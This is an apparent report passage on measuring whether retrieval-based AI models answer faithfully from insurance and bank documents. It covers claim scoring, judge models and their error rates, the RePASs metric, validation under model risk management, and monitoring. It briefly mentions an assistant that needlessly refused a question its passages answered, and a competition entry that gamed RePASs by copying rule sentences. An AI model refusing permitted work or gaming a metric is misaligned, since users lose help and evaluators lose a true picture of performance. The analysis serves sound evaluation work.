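Some test answers are easy to mark. If a question asks only for a time limit, a program can compare the answer with the correct number, such as 21 days. Longer answers can mix accurate statements with a wrong one, so testers usually score each claim separately.

### Counting supported claims

The standard method starts by splitting an answer into claims, meaning statements that can each be right or wrong independently. A person or a program then checks each claim against the supplied passages. The score is the share of claims that the passages support:

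faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose a customer in the unoccupied-home example plans to be away for 25 days and asks how long the cover lasts. The model receives clause 7 and the endorsement, and its answer contains four claims.

| Claim in the answer | Do the passages support it? |
|---|---|
| Clause 7 limits cover for water damage while you are away | Yes |
| An endorsement changes that limit | Yes |
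| Your limit is 30 days | No, the endorsement sets 21 |
| Cover for water damage stops after the limit | Yes |

The answer scores 3/4, or 75%, even though a customer who relies on it will have no cover for water damage on the last four days of the trip.

The ratio has other weaknesses. Adding six accurate but trivial sentences would raise the score to 90% without making the answer safer. An answer containing only the first claim would score 100% but be useless to the customer. The score also depends on how the answer is split into claims. Counting the first two claims as one would lower it to 67%, even though the text had not changed.

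Giving important claims more weight only partly solves the problem. If the number of days counted for half the score, this answer would get 50%. An answer with the right number and three unsupported minor claims would get the same score, though it is much less dangerous. It is better to fail the whole answer if any decisive claim is unsupported, however many others are right. A claim is decisive if changing it would change what the customer does or what the insurer pays. Limits, amounts, dates, conditions and the verdict on an insurance claim are usually decisive. The insurer can report the ordinary ratio separately for the remaining claims. The expert who writes the reference answer can mark the decisive claims at the same time, and add any that a complete answer must contain.

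FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, applies an even stricter rule. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. A response fails if it contains a single unsupported claim, except for things like greetings that need no support. The benchmark also fails responses that avoid the request, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3" when the user asked why revenue fell. This second rule lowered models' scores by 1% to 5%. An insurer could adopt the second rule unchanged, but the first would penalize a harmless unsupported remark as heavily as a wrong limit.

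### Ways to check a claim

Researchers judge the other methods against human experts. An expert knows that an endorsement overrides a booklet and can tell whether a paraphrase has changed the meaning. But experts are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree. In InsClaimBench, pairs of claims experts disagreed on about 9% of individual rules.

An entailment model is a much cheaper alternative. It is usually a small language model trained to estimate the probability that one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a checker built around such a model. In text that stayed close to its source, the checker found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a judge model, and raised about a quarter fewer false alarms. On news summaries, which paraphrase heavily, it did little better than chance.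 Answers for customers often put contract terms into everyday language, so insurers should test an entailment model on their own answers before relying on it.

A judge model handles paraphrase better and can combine several passages, but it must be given those passages. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on a collection of labelled claims. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good claims left alone, where 0.5 is chance. The judges scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but without the source it still scored far below the cheapest judge with it.

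In one example, an assistant needlessly refused to answer, telling a user that its passages did not give the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that was given only the answer flagged no problem in three separate runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The judge should receive the same passages as the assistant. Giving the judge a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the source removed most of the benefit of supplying the source, although a reference helped on questions with a single right answer. In another test, requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

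Software can compare numbers, dates and names exactly, with very little computation. During testing, it should compare them with the expected values in the test set. Once the assistant is in use, there are no expected values, so the software can only check whether a number appears somewhere in the passages, as "60 days" does.

### ObliQA and RePASs

*RIRAG* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the ObliQA questions and RePASs, the measure that Deußer and colleagues used to score answers about the rules of the Abu Dhabi Global Market. GPT-4 Turbo wrote all 27,869 questions. Experts from the market's authority reviewed 991 of them and considered all 991 realistic. They rated 87% of the accompanying passages as relevant and another 9% as relevant but not a direct answer.

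RePASs needs no reference answers. It compares every sentence of an answer with every sentence of the passages to calculate the three parts of its score:

- **Entailment (E).** For each answer sentence, an entailment model finds the passage sentence that supports it most strongly. E is the average of these probabilities.
- **Contradiction (C).** This is the same average for the passage sentence that contradicts each answer sentence most strongly.
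- **Obligation coverage (O).** Another model picks out the passage sentences that state obligations. O is the share of them that some answer sentence entails with a probability above 0.7.

For answers written by experts, Gokhan and colleagues report a combined score, (E − C + O + 1) / 3, of

(0.764 − 0.334 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.81.

The experts' answers covered every obligation but lost points for contradiction, which suggests that the entailment model flagged conflicts where there were none. The formula also gives too much credit to empty answers. An answer that the passages neither support nor contradict, and that covers no obligations, still scores 1/3.

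This is partly why the models that Deußer and colleagues tested scored almost as well without passages as with them. The researchers conclude that testers should not rank systems by RePASs alone and should always report a run without passages for comparison.

RePASs is also easy to game. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos, 2024) describes a competition entry that copied the obligation sentences from the passages and joined them together. The entry scored 0.947, while experts scored 0.859. When a language model reworded the same obligations as answers to the question, the score fell to 0.562. A bank that chose its assistant by this measure could get one that copies rules instead of explaining them.

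RePASs also has a problem with endorsements, because it tries to match each answer sentence to a single passage sentence that supports it. Clause 7 says that cover stops after 60 days, and the endorsement only replaces 60 with 21, so no single sentence supports the right answer, "cover stops after 21 days". Clause 7 contradicts that answer and fully supports "cover stops after 60 days", so RePASs would probably score the wrong answer higher. Deußer and colleagues describe a similar effect in Australian case law, where an accurate summary contradicts part of its source because judgments set out arguments that the court goes on to reject. An insurer that wants to use an entailment model could first apply the endorsement to the clause, then score answers against the combined text.

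### Giving numbers half the weight

Xiong, Ghezavat and Hirpara (2026), in *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG*, built a system that scores its own answers and tries again when the score is too low. The score is

0.5 × numbers + 0.3 × grounding + 0.2 × completeness.

"Numbers" is 1 if every number in the answer appears in the passages and 0 otherwise. Grounding is the share of claims that the passages support, and completeness is the share of the question that the answer addresses. The four-claim answer above contains a 30 that appears in neither passage, so it would score

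0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.425.

The system accepts a first attempt only if it scores at least 0.5, so it would reject this answer, retrieve more passages and try again. But the threshold falls to 0.4 for the second attempt, so the same answer would pass if the model repeated its mistake. If no attempt passes, the system returns the one with the highest score instead of abstaining. An answer that gave 60 days would score at least 0.925 and pass immediately, because both clause 7 and the endorsement contain the number 60. Half the weight is therefore not enough to block a wrong limit. An insurer would need a fixed threshold, a rule that rejects any answer with a number that fails the check, and a person to take over when no attempt passes.

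The number check also rejected correct answers because it treated figures such as "$394.3 billion" and "$394,300 million" as different. A rejected correct answer could then be replaced by a wrong one. Removing the check raised the share of accepted answers from 31% to 32%, a difference well within the margin of error. Converting all figures to the same unit before comparing them would prevent many of these mistakes.

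In the paper's headline result, accuracy on the 150 open FinanceBench questions rose from 53% with one attempt to 86% with retries, but the judge could see the reference answers. Without them, as in real use, the judge accepted only 31% of answers. It sent 33 questions back for another attempt, and the system corrected 12 of them. Xiong and colleagues identify the judge's weakness as the main obstacle to using the system.

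### When reference answers score badly

Reference answers should do well on any sound measure of faithfulness, but in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (Caillaut, Qader and colleagues, 2025) they scored lower than every model's answers, by 0.14 to 0.21 on average. The researchers compared language models they had trained for finance with the originals on five sets of questions with documents. A judge model split each answer into claims and labelled each one as supported, contradicted, unsupported or ambiguous. Ambiguous claims counted as supported.

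Caillaut and colleagues concluded that the reference answers were very poor and contained more hallucinations than the models' answers. That may be partly true, but people who write reference answers often draw on a whole report, while the judge sees only an excerpt. A correct statement can therefore lack support in that excerpt.

However, one of their own examples suggests that the measure was also at fault. A passage listed two figures for a company's cash flow, $5,641 and $9,108, without the year for either. The question was about 2023, and the reference answer was "$5,641 million". One model replied "$5,641" and scored 0.20. Another gave $9,108 in a full sentence and scored 1.00. Both figures came from the passage, so the answers deserved equal scores for faithfulness, yet the one that matched the reference scored lower. The researchers had trained their models to answer briefly, and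 they suspect that the judge penalised brevity.

The score of 0.20 is also odd because an answer with one claim can only score 0 or 1 under the study's formula. The judge may have split the figure into several claims, or the score may come from the five-point rating that the prompt also requested, on which the lowest mark would be 0.20. For one model, the average share of correct claims was 0.87 and the average share of incorrect claims was 0.34, but the two cannot add up to more than 1 because the formulas give them the same denominator. It is safer to have the judge model only label the claims and use ordinary software to count them.

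Before scoring any model, an insurer should score its own reference answers with the same measure. Nearly all of them should pass. Each failure means either the reference answer or the measure is wrong, and a person who reads the passages can usually tell which. The insurer should also include pairs of a short correct answer, such as "21 days", and a fluent sentence that wrongly gives 30, to check that the measure does not score the longer answer higher.

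### How often judge models agree with people

A judge model can have high overall accuracy and still miss almost every bad response. Jacovi and colleagues tested three judge models, each with seven prompts, on about 400 human-labelled responses, roughly 15% of which were bad. With one prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 84% of the time but caught only 1–2% of the bad responses, because it passed nearly everything. With another, it agreed 81% of the time but caught 68% of the bad responses. Evaluating a judge therefore requires both the share of bad responses it catches and the share of good responses it passes.

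The benchmark's second version uses newer judges. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested them for *The FACTS Leaderboard* on 320 labelled responses. Going by the published precision and recall, GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 bad responses and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge agreed with two of the researchers on 88.3% of answers to questions about statutes. It wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed 0.9%.

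| Judge and test | Bad answers caught | Good answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its most lenient prompt (Jacovi and colleagues) | 2% | 99% |
| GPT-4o with its best prompt (Jacovi and colleagues) | 68% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Cheng and colleagues) | 49% | 83% |
| GPT-5 (Cheng and colleagues) | 68% | 73% |
| Judge of statute questions (*Beyond Case Law*) | 97% | 85% |

The statute judge probably did better because its task was easier. Its questions had official answers, whereas the FACTS judges had to find any unsupported claim in a long response. Newer models may also do better than GPT-5, but an insurer would need its own labelled answers to confirm that.

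Errors this large can severely distort a reported rate. If 4% of an assistant's answers were bad, a judge with GPT-5's error rates would flag about 29% of all answers as bad, and nearly all of the flagged answers would be good.

A judge that is too strict can still rank systems correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal expert and two students scored 323 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They rated 41.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while the judge rated only 8.8% useful. The models still ranked in the same order because the judge was strict with all of them. A bank could use such a judge to choose between two assistants, but not to report to its risk committee how often either one is wrong.

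Judges can also favour their own answers. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, which is why FACTS Grounding averages the verdicts of several judges. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a majority vote of three judges usually helped, but the best single judge did better on one set of questions. An insurer can avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by choosing a judge from a different developer than its assistant's model.

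### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the judge's two error rates are known, a simple formula recovers the true rate of bad answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt it from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of bad answers caught − false alarm rate)

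Suppose a judge flags 6% of an assistant's answers. Experts have established that it catches 80% of bad answers and passes 97% of good ones, so its false alarm rate is 3%. Then

(0.06 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.03 / 0.77 ≈ 0.039, or about 3.9%.

The result is easier to follow with 10,000 answers:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 312 | 78 | 390 |
| Good answers | 288 | 9,322 | 9,610 |
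| All answers | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The judge misses a fifth of the bad answers, but its count of bad answers is still too high, because good answers are so common that the small share it wrongly flags outnumbers the bad ones it misses. Almost half of the flagged answers are fine. When bad answers are much more common, the same judge's count is too low.

The corrected rate is sensitive to the judge's false alarm rate. If the judge really passed 96% of good answers, the true rate would be 2.6%, and if it passed 98%, 5.1%. The insurer therefore needs enough expert-labelled answers. Suppose the judge scored 3,000 answers, and its error rates are estimated from 100 bad and 300 good labelled answers. The 95% confidence interval that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend then runs from 0.8% to 6.4%. With 1,200 good labelled answers instead of 300, it narrows to between 2.2% and 5.6%. When errors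 are rare, labelling more good answers usually helps most.

Bad answers are harder to collect. At a true failure rate of 3.9%, experts would have to read about 2,600 random answers to find 100 bad ones. The insurer can save time by changing the limit in good answers or by using failures from the altered-clause test. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the set should include as many real failures as possible. It should also include plenty of bad answers that give the usual market terms instead of the contract's, because a judge may accept them.

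The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is weak. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends first checking the number in the denominator, called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It is 0.77 in the example, but was only about 0.40 for GPT-5 on the FACTS responses. Errors in the estimated rates grow as J shrinks, because the formula divides by it.

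Fiedler also warns against measuring a judge on one model's answers and applying the correction to another's. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Using the same correction for both models could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better one is worse. An insurer that compares its current model with a replacement should have experts label some answers from each. The formula corrects only the overall rate, so a person still has to check which of the 600 flagged answers are wrong.

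### Hallucination rates measured without documents

Published "hallucination rates" often come from tests in which the model receives no documents. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a prominent example, models answer factual questions from parametric knowledge, and the scoring rewards them for declining when they lack that knowledge. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly.

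GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, meaning it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, or about 49% of all questions, and mostly declined the rest. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, because it usually declined when it couldn't answer correctly. At the benchmark's launch, only three leading models scored above zero on its overall index, mainly because the others gave so many wrong answers instead of declining.

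None of these figures measures faithfulness, because the test supplies no document for the answers to be faithful to. A model with a high rate on this test could still copy "21 days" correctly from an endorsement, while one that declines to answer when asked for an obscure fact could still replace an unusual contract term with a common one without signaling any doubt.

Tests by Cheng and colleagues confirm that a model can be better than another at answering from memory but worse at answering from documents. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.1% of factual questions correctly from memory but scored 36.2% on the tasks with documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% from memory and 69.9% with documents. A bank that chose between them by their scores from memory would have picked o3, which did much worse with documents.

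A high rate on AA-Omniscience gives an insurer reason to check how the model behaves when the search finds nothing useful, because a model that guesses at unknown facts may also guess at a missing clause. The insurer can measure this directly by running the unanswerable questions in its test set with its own documents and instructions.

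## Approving the system and monitoring it in use

Before an insurer lets customers use an assistant that has scored well in testing, someone still has to decide which questions it may answer, who checks the answers and how many errors are too many. In model risk management (MRM), validation provides the evidence for these decisions. Validation depends on effective challenge, the independent criticism that SR 11-7 called for. According to *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026), the critics need expertise and enough authority to influence what a bank does with its model.

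### Whether to validate at all

Most banks skipped validation when they introduced Microsoft Copilot and similar assistants, according to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a Risk.net commentary. They classified the assistants as productivity tools rather than models, which let them deploy quickly. But Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated generative AI by default even before SR 26-2 left it out of federal guidance.

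The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net that "you cannot validate a foundation model", a general-purpose model that firms adapt to many tasks. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, agrees that such models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense, but he still wants banks to validate generative systems and the applications built on them so that model risk management covers risks such as hallucination. His argument is strongest for an assistant with a narrow task. An insurer can test whether an assistant gives the right limits for the insurer's own policies, but no bank can test everything an employee might ask Copilot.

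### Defining the use and rating the harm

The procedure starts with a written statement of what the system may do. The household insurer might let its assistant tell customers what their own policies provide, but not decide claims or recommend cover. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* that people can easily use a general-purpose model for unapproved tasks. They suggest restricting the software to the approved task.

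The next step is a risk rating, which sets the minimum amount of validation and monitoring. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who work at Wells Fargo but give their own views, base it on how much the business relies on the output, how much damage errors could do, how complex the model is and how feasible the necessary controls are.

*Getting the GenAI balance right* (2025), a conference abstract, argues that a RAG system's extra components do not require equally complex validation and that validation should be proportionate to the system's use. The household insurer's assistant would therefore need more validation when it answers customers than when it helps claims handlers, even if its error rate is the same.

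### Independent tests of the whole system

Developers test the system first. Validators then review that work and run their own tests, using questions the developers have not seen. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early method for banks. Software groups the passages in the document store by topic and samples each group, so that the test also covers topics users seldom ask about. A language model then writes questions about the sampled passages. Validators break down the scores by topic, by question type and by both together, since a system may answer simple questions on a topic well and complex ones badly.

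This method can mark correct answers as wrong when one part of a contract changes another. A question written from clause 7 alone has the expected answer "60 days", so the test would penalise the assistant for correctly applying the endorsement. The method includes questions that need several sources, but the validator would have to make sure the software samples linked passages together.

Sudjianto and colleagues also use human-labelled answers to convert each automatic score into the probability that a person would call an answer supported. Conformal prediction then determines which verdicts are certain enough to accept without human review. Suppose the labelled answers produce a cut-off of 75%. An answer with a 92% probability of being supported passes, and one with a 15% probability fails, because it has an 85% probability of being unsupported. An answer with a 60% probability goes to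 a person, because neither verdict reaches the cut-off. This uses experts' time well but cannot correct a poor score. For example, if "21 days" and "30 days" get the same similarity score, they also get the same probability.

In 2024 these specialists were wary of judge models, which they considered opaque and likely to share the blind spots of the models being assessed. Later work accepts judge models under tighter controls. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) call them necessary but not sufficient, and recommend using several judges, defining the criteria clearly and comparing the judges' verdicts with those of experts.

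They argue mainly that validators should examine the whole system: its data, design, performance, governance and technical implementation. To find the cause of a wrong answer, validators can repeat the question while changing one component at a time. If the assistant switches from "60 days" to "21 days" when a tester adds the endorsement to the prompt by hand, the error came from the search. Informa Connect suggests also swapping in another supplier's language model, where feasible, to see whether the controls still work.

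Bhattacharyya and colleagues add two checks. Validators can put the same questions to the development and live versions of the system, which may answer differently, and they can compare the system with a simpler one. For example, ordinary software could look up the customer's limit in the policy record and display it beside the endorsement. If that would satisfy most customers, the insurer may not need a language model for this question.

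AI agents can take over some of the validators' work, such as reading developers' documents and drafting findings. But *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* warns that comparing an agent with manual work credits the agent with gains that come from digitised records and ordinary automated tests. An agent could get credit for repeating a discrepancy that those tests already reported. A fairer comparison would use the same records and tests with and without the agent.

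### What suppliers disclose

Most insurers rent their language models, so validators cannot inspect everything. Project MindForge, an industry group led by Singapore's central bank, has published detailed advice on this problem. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026) describes a 173-page operational handbook and 23 pages of case studies from DBS, Julius Baer, Prudential and an unnamed investment firm. The handbook came out in March 2026, before Singapore's final guidelines, but *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (Mondo Visione, 2026) says periodic updates will reflect what the regulator expects.

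Suppliers tend to decline requests for information about their training data, partly because it is commercially sensitive, according to Fintech News Singapore's account of the handbook. Most firms have no documented process for deciding whether to press further. The handbook offers a standard form, the AI Card, for suppliers to describe a model's intended use, limitations, monitoring and training data. The *FCCI Technology Operationalisation Guidelines* (2025) from ITFA, a trade finance association, also propose a common framework for firms and suppliers and include an example model card.

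When a supplier's answers are incomplete, the firm can ask for an indemnity, bring in an outside auditor or run its own "compensatory" tests. The last column of the table applies the idea of compensatory testing to the household insurer.

| What the validator wants | What the supplier may offer | What the insurer can do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and known limits | A completed AI Card | Test the model on its own policies |
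| Details of training data | Often a refusal, perhaps with an indemnity | Use altered-clause tests to look for memorised terms |
| Evidence that safeguards work | An outside auditor's report | Try to make the safeguards fail |
| Notice of changes | Release notes, or direct notice if the contract requires it | Repeat a fixed set of questions every day |

The insurer's own tests are more useful for checking answers about its policies than an indemnity or an audit of the supplier. An indemnity pays only after something has gone wrong, and it cannot restore a customer's trust. An auditor can confirm that a supplier follows a recognised standard, but this is weak evidence that the model will notice an endorsement to a policy.

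The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, takes a similar view. Its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that suppliers' disclosures generally do not address risks specific to finance. If no available control reduces the risk enough, a firm may decide not to use the supplier's model. British firms also cannot leave the checking to the authorities. In July 2026 the authorities announced that they would oversee certain services of four large cloud and technology providers, but, as Informa Connect points out, this oversight does not prove that a firm has set up those services properly.

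### Setting limits and deciding

The FSB prefers firms to set performance thresholds before they see the results. Otherwise a team under pressure to launch could accept whatever error rate it measured. Payzun and colleagues add that averages can hide rare but severe failures, which is a reason to set a separate limit for each type of error. The OCC's framework sets no pass mark, so banks have to choose their own, as does the household insurer. The figures below are invented.

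| Type of error | Highest acceptable rate | Result if the rate is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong limit, amount, date or verdict | 1% | No release to customers |
| Endorsement missing from the prompt | 1% | Repair the links and test again |
| Unsupported minor statement | 5% | Limited release with a deadline for repair |
| Needless refusal | 10% | Release only if enough staff can take the extra calls |

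For the first two rows, the validator should compare the limit with the highest error rate still plausible after the test, not just the observed rate. Even a perfect result on 100 independent questions would not show that the system meets either limit, because the true error rate could still be about 3%.

The validator also records remaining weaknesses. For example, the validator might note that the assistant often misreads policies in which two endorsements change the same clause, and that it must pass questions about these policies to staff. The entry should include the deadline for fixing the weakness and the person responsible.

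Payzun and colleagues describe three possible outcomes: approval, conditional approval and rejection. To illustrate how conditional approval might work, the FSB describes an insurer that gives a RAG system to some of its claims staff. Qualified people review every output before use, no output goes directly to customers, and the insurer will expand the system only after further tests, including checks that its answers remain stable.

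Developers should not approve their own system. The Edge Singapore reports that a committee of senior leaders from different parts of DBS assesses every use of AI before launch. Yeo adds that the bank tracks all its AI models in a central repository and released CodeBuddy, its coding assistant, in phases. These accounts don't cover how many errors the controls prevent. A smaller insurer could let a department head approve low-risk tools and reserve the committee for systems that answer customers. In both cases, validators need the authority to take an objection to someone senior to whoever wants to launch.

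### Whether reviewers catch errors

Sharma calls human review "the single most important control" for risks such as hallucination. Banks rely on it heavily. The Straits Times' *Human review remains critical in processes* (2025) reports that relationship managers at OCBC, a Singapore bank, review and refine AI-written drafts before internal teams assess them again.

It is much less clear how often reviewers catch a wrong term in a fluent answer with a citation. The FSB warns of automation bias, meaning too much reliance on a system's output, and of reviewers who approve everything, but it gives no detection rate. Sharma cites real-time testing for a related recommendation but keeps the results confidential. The legal research study by Magesh and colleagues offers indirect evidence, since disagreement between graders is not the same as a missed error. Its graders disagreed on about one answer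 in seven even though finding errors was their whole task, and an employee with a customer on the phone will probably do worse.

A citation can make review less effective when the cited clause seems to confirm a wrong answer, as with the missed endorsement. For high-risk answers, the insurer could have reviewers look up the limit before they see the assistant's draft, although this would lose much of the time the assistant saves.

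An insurer can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in drafts that have not gone to customers. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. The planted errors should include cited answers that omit an endorsement, since obvious mistakes alone would overstate the reviewers' accuracy.

The FSB also suggests investigating people who consistently approve the system's output without changes. This is fair only with enough data. If 1% of drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer has about a 13% chance of finding no errors in 200 drafts, but a reviewer who approves 1,000 in a row unchanged has almost certainly missed some.

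### Keeping a record of each answer

Once the system is in use, the insurer needs to be able to reconstruct any answer the assistant gave. For each answer, the log should record the time, policy number, question, passages supplied, answer and result of any check. It should also identify the versions of the language model, the search software and the standing instruction.

The log should store the passages themselves or link to copies that never change. If it links only to "the current booklet", an investigator who follows the link after the next revision will read the new edition instead of the text the model received.

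Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest recording all interactions or a sample of them. A sample may be enough to detect misuse, but an insurer cannot correct an answer it did not record, so it should log every answer given to customers and protect their data appropriately.

### Testing again after a change

A new model can score higher on benchmarks but refuse fewer questions or cite sources differently. Payzun and colleagues recommend treating any change to the language model, search, prompt or safeguards as a controlled change. Before release, the firm tests the changed system on questions the old system answered acceptably, questions it is known to have failed, and high-risk cases.

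The insurer should compare the two versions question by question, because a version with fewer errors overall may still make new ones. Suppose the old model gets 6 of 300 questions wrong and the new one gets 5 wrong. The new model may have corrected five of the old errors and introduced four others. If all four concern endorsements, the insurer should keep the old model until it has fixed them.

That is possible only if the insurer knows about the change. Many contracts do not require suppliers to announce AI updates, according to Fintech News Singapore, so the insurer should ask for a clause requiring notice when it signs or renews. It can also run the same 50 questions every night. One different answer may be chance, because a language model's answers can vary, but several on the same night suggest that something has changed.

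Changes to documents can cause less obvious problems. Suppose the insurer reduces the limit in clause 7 from 60 days to 45 from 1 June. Testers should ask about dates before and after the change, since a claim for damage in May still depends on the old limit. But the customer's endorsement says "In clause 7, replace 60 with 21", and the clause no longer contains 60. The assistant might reasonably answer 21 or 45, or report that the endorsement no longer matches the clause. Legal staff need to decide what the endorsement now means and, if necessary, issue a new one before the revised booklet enters the document store.

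### Sampling answers in use

Testing before launch cannot cover everything customers will ask. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend a monitoring plan that specifies how often to check, what to measure, which results are acceptable and what to do when performance falls. They also suggest tracking changes in what customers ask about. After a severe flood, for example, customers may ask about clauses that the original tests barely covered. The FSB adds that the people responsible for monitoring should not have designed or developed the system.

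The usual method is to check a random sample. Suppose a reviewer who finds every error checks 300 answers a month and raises an alarm at seven or more errors. If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of an alarm is

1 − Σ C(300, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 6.

The sum gives the probability of six errors or fewer, and C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are wrong. If the error rate stays at 1%, the reviewer finds an average of three errors a month, and a false alarm sounds in about 3% of months. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the average rises to six errors, but the alarm sounds in only about 39% of months. There is a 22% chance that it will stay silent for three months in a row.

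Lowering the threshold would catch more real problems but also cause more false alarms. A larger sample can improve detection without that drawback.

| Answers checked | Errors that trigger the alarm | Chance of an alarm at a 1% error rate | Chance of an alarm at a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7 | 3% | 39% |
| 900 | 15 | 4% | 79% |
| 1,500 | 23 | 3% | 92% |

An insurer that can check only 300 answers a month could combine three months to reach 900, but it would then learn of problems later. A monthly sample of 300 can still detect large failures. If the error rate jumps to 5%, a sample of that size triggers the alarm in about 99% of months.

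Reviewers also miss errors. A reviewer who catches 70% of them would see an error rate of 1.4% when the true rate is 2%, and the chance of an alarm would fall from 39% to about 13%. The insurer should therefore use the share of planted errors its reviewers catch when it chooses the threshold.

Choosing carefully which answers to review often helps more than reviewing a larger sample. Suppose 2% of questions concern policies with an endorsement that changes the relevant limit, and the assistant starts to get half of these wrong. If the error rate elsewhere stays at 1%, the overall rate rises to about 2%, which the alarm misses in most months. A random sample of 300 contains only about six such answers. If the reviewer instead checks 30 of them and 270 others, about 15 of the 30 will be wrong and the problem will be obvious.

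The insurer then has to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate. With 15 errors in the first group and three in the second, the simple average is 18 out of 300, or 6%. Because the first group accounts for only 2% of questions, the correct estimate is

0.02 × 15/30 + 0.98 × 3/270 ≈ 0.021, or about 2.1%.

Software can help choose which answers people should check. Computer Weekly reports that Lloyds Banking Group uses other models to check one model's output, an approach the bank calls "agent as a judge". A judge model can screen every answer, but people should still check some of those it passes.

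Complaints are another source of cases, and a single complaint is enough to justify an investigation. The insurer should keep them separate from the random sample, because people who complain are not typical customers. A month without complaints is weak evidence that the answers were right, since most customers who are wrongly told "60 days" will never learn that their limit was 21 days.

### Correcting past answers

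When the insurer confirms a serious error, it should first stop the assistant from repeating the answer. It could send all questions about unoccupied homes to staff while the rest of the system keeps running. The FSB similarly suggests limiting a system to lower-risk uses, or increasing human oversight, until the firm has dealt with the problem.

The insurer can then use the log to find who else received a wrong answer. Suppose the link between clause 7 and its endorsements failed for six weeks, and 900 answers in that time used the clause. The insurer matches their policy numbers against its list of endorsements and finds 18 customers whose limit differs from the booklet's. For each customer's question, it works out the right answer from the policy in force on the relevant date, and staff check the results. Seventeen customers received the wrong limit, and the other had asked about something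 the endorsement did not affect, so the insurer has to contact 17 people instead of 900. Checking only the answers that reviewers or the judge model had flagged might have missed most of the 17.

The insurer should contact customers who received the wrong answer, because correcting the assistant would not help those who never ask again. Customers who are away or about to leave should hear first, preferably by phone, because they can still arrange for someone to stay in the house. The message should state the correct limit, quote the endorsement and say plainly that the earlier answer was wrong.

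The correction will come too late for some customers. If a pipe has already burst, the claim should go to a person with the authority to consider what the insurer told the customer as well as what the policy provides. The insurer can check the log to see whether the customer asked before the trip or only after the damage, which matters if the customer claims to have relied on the answer, as Jake Moffatt did.

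## Auditing internal mechanisms, and whether model risk managers do it

The log records what the assistant received and what it answered, but not how the model produced the answer. Suppose two insurers each give their model the endorsement from the unoccupied-home example, and both models answer "21 days". One model copied the number from the endorsement, while the other did not use the endorsement and gave 21 because that limit was common in its training text. Both answers are faithful and correct, but the second model will be wrong when a customer's endorsement sets a limit of 14 days.

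An internal mechanism audit examines a model's computations to learn how it reached its answers. The altered-clause test can already distinguish these two models without looking inside them, so an internal audit is worth doing only if it adds something else. It might check live answers, for which nobody has prepared an altered policy, or show which part of a model caused an error and therefore which repair to try.

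It might also expose a shortcut that the outside test misses. Suppose a third model always gives the last number in the policy. If the endorsement came at the end, the model would answer 21, 17 and 40 correctly and pass the altered-clause test. But if another endorsement followed, cutting the time for reporting a theft from 30 days to 14, the model would give the customer the wrong answer, that cover for an empty home lasts 14 days.

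### The parts of a model and the tools for examining them

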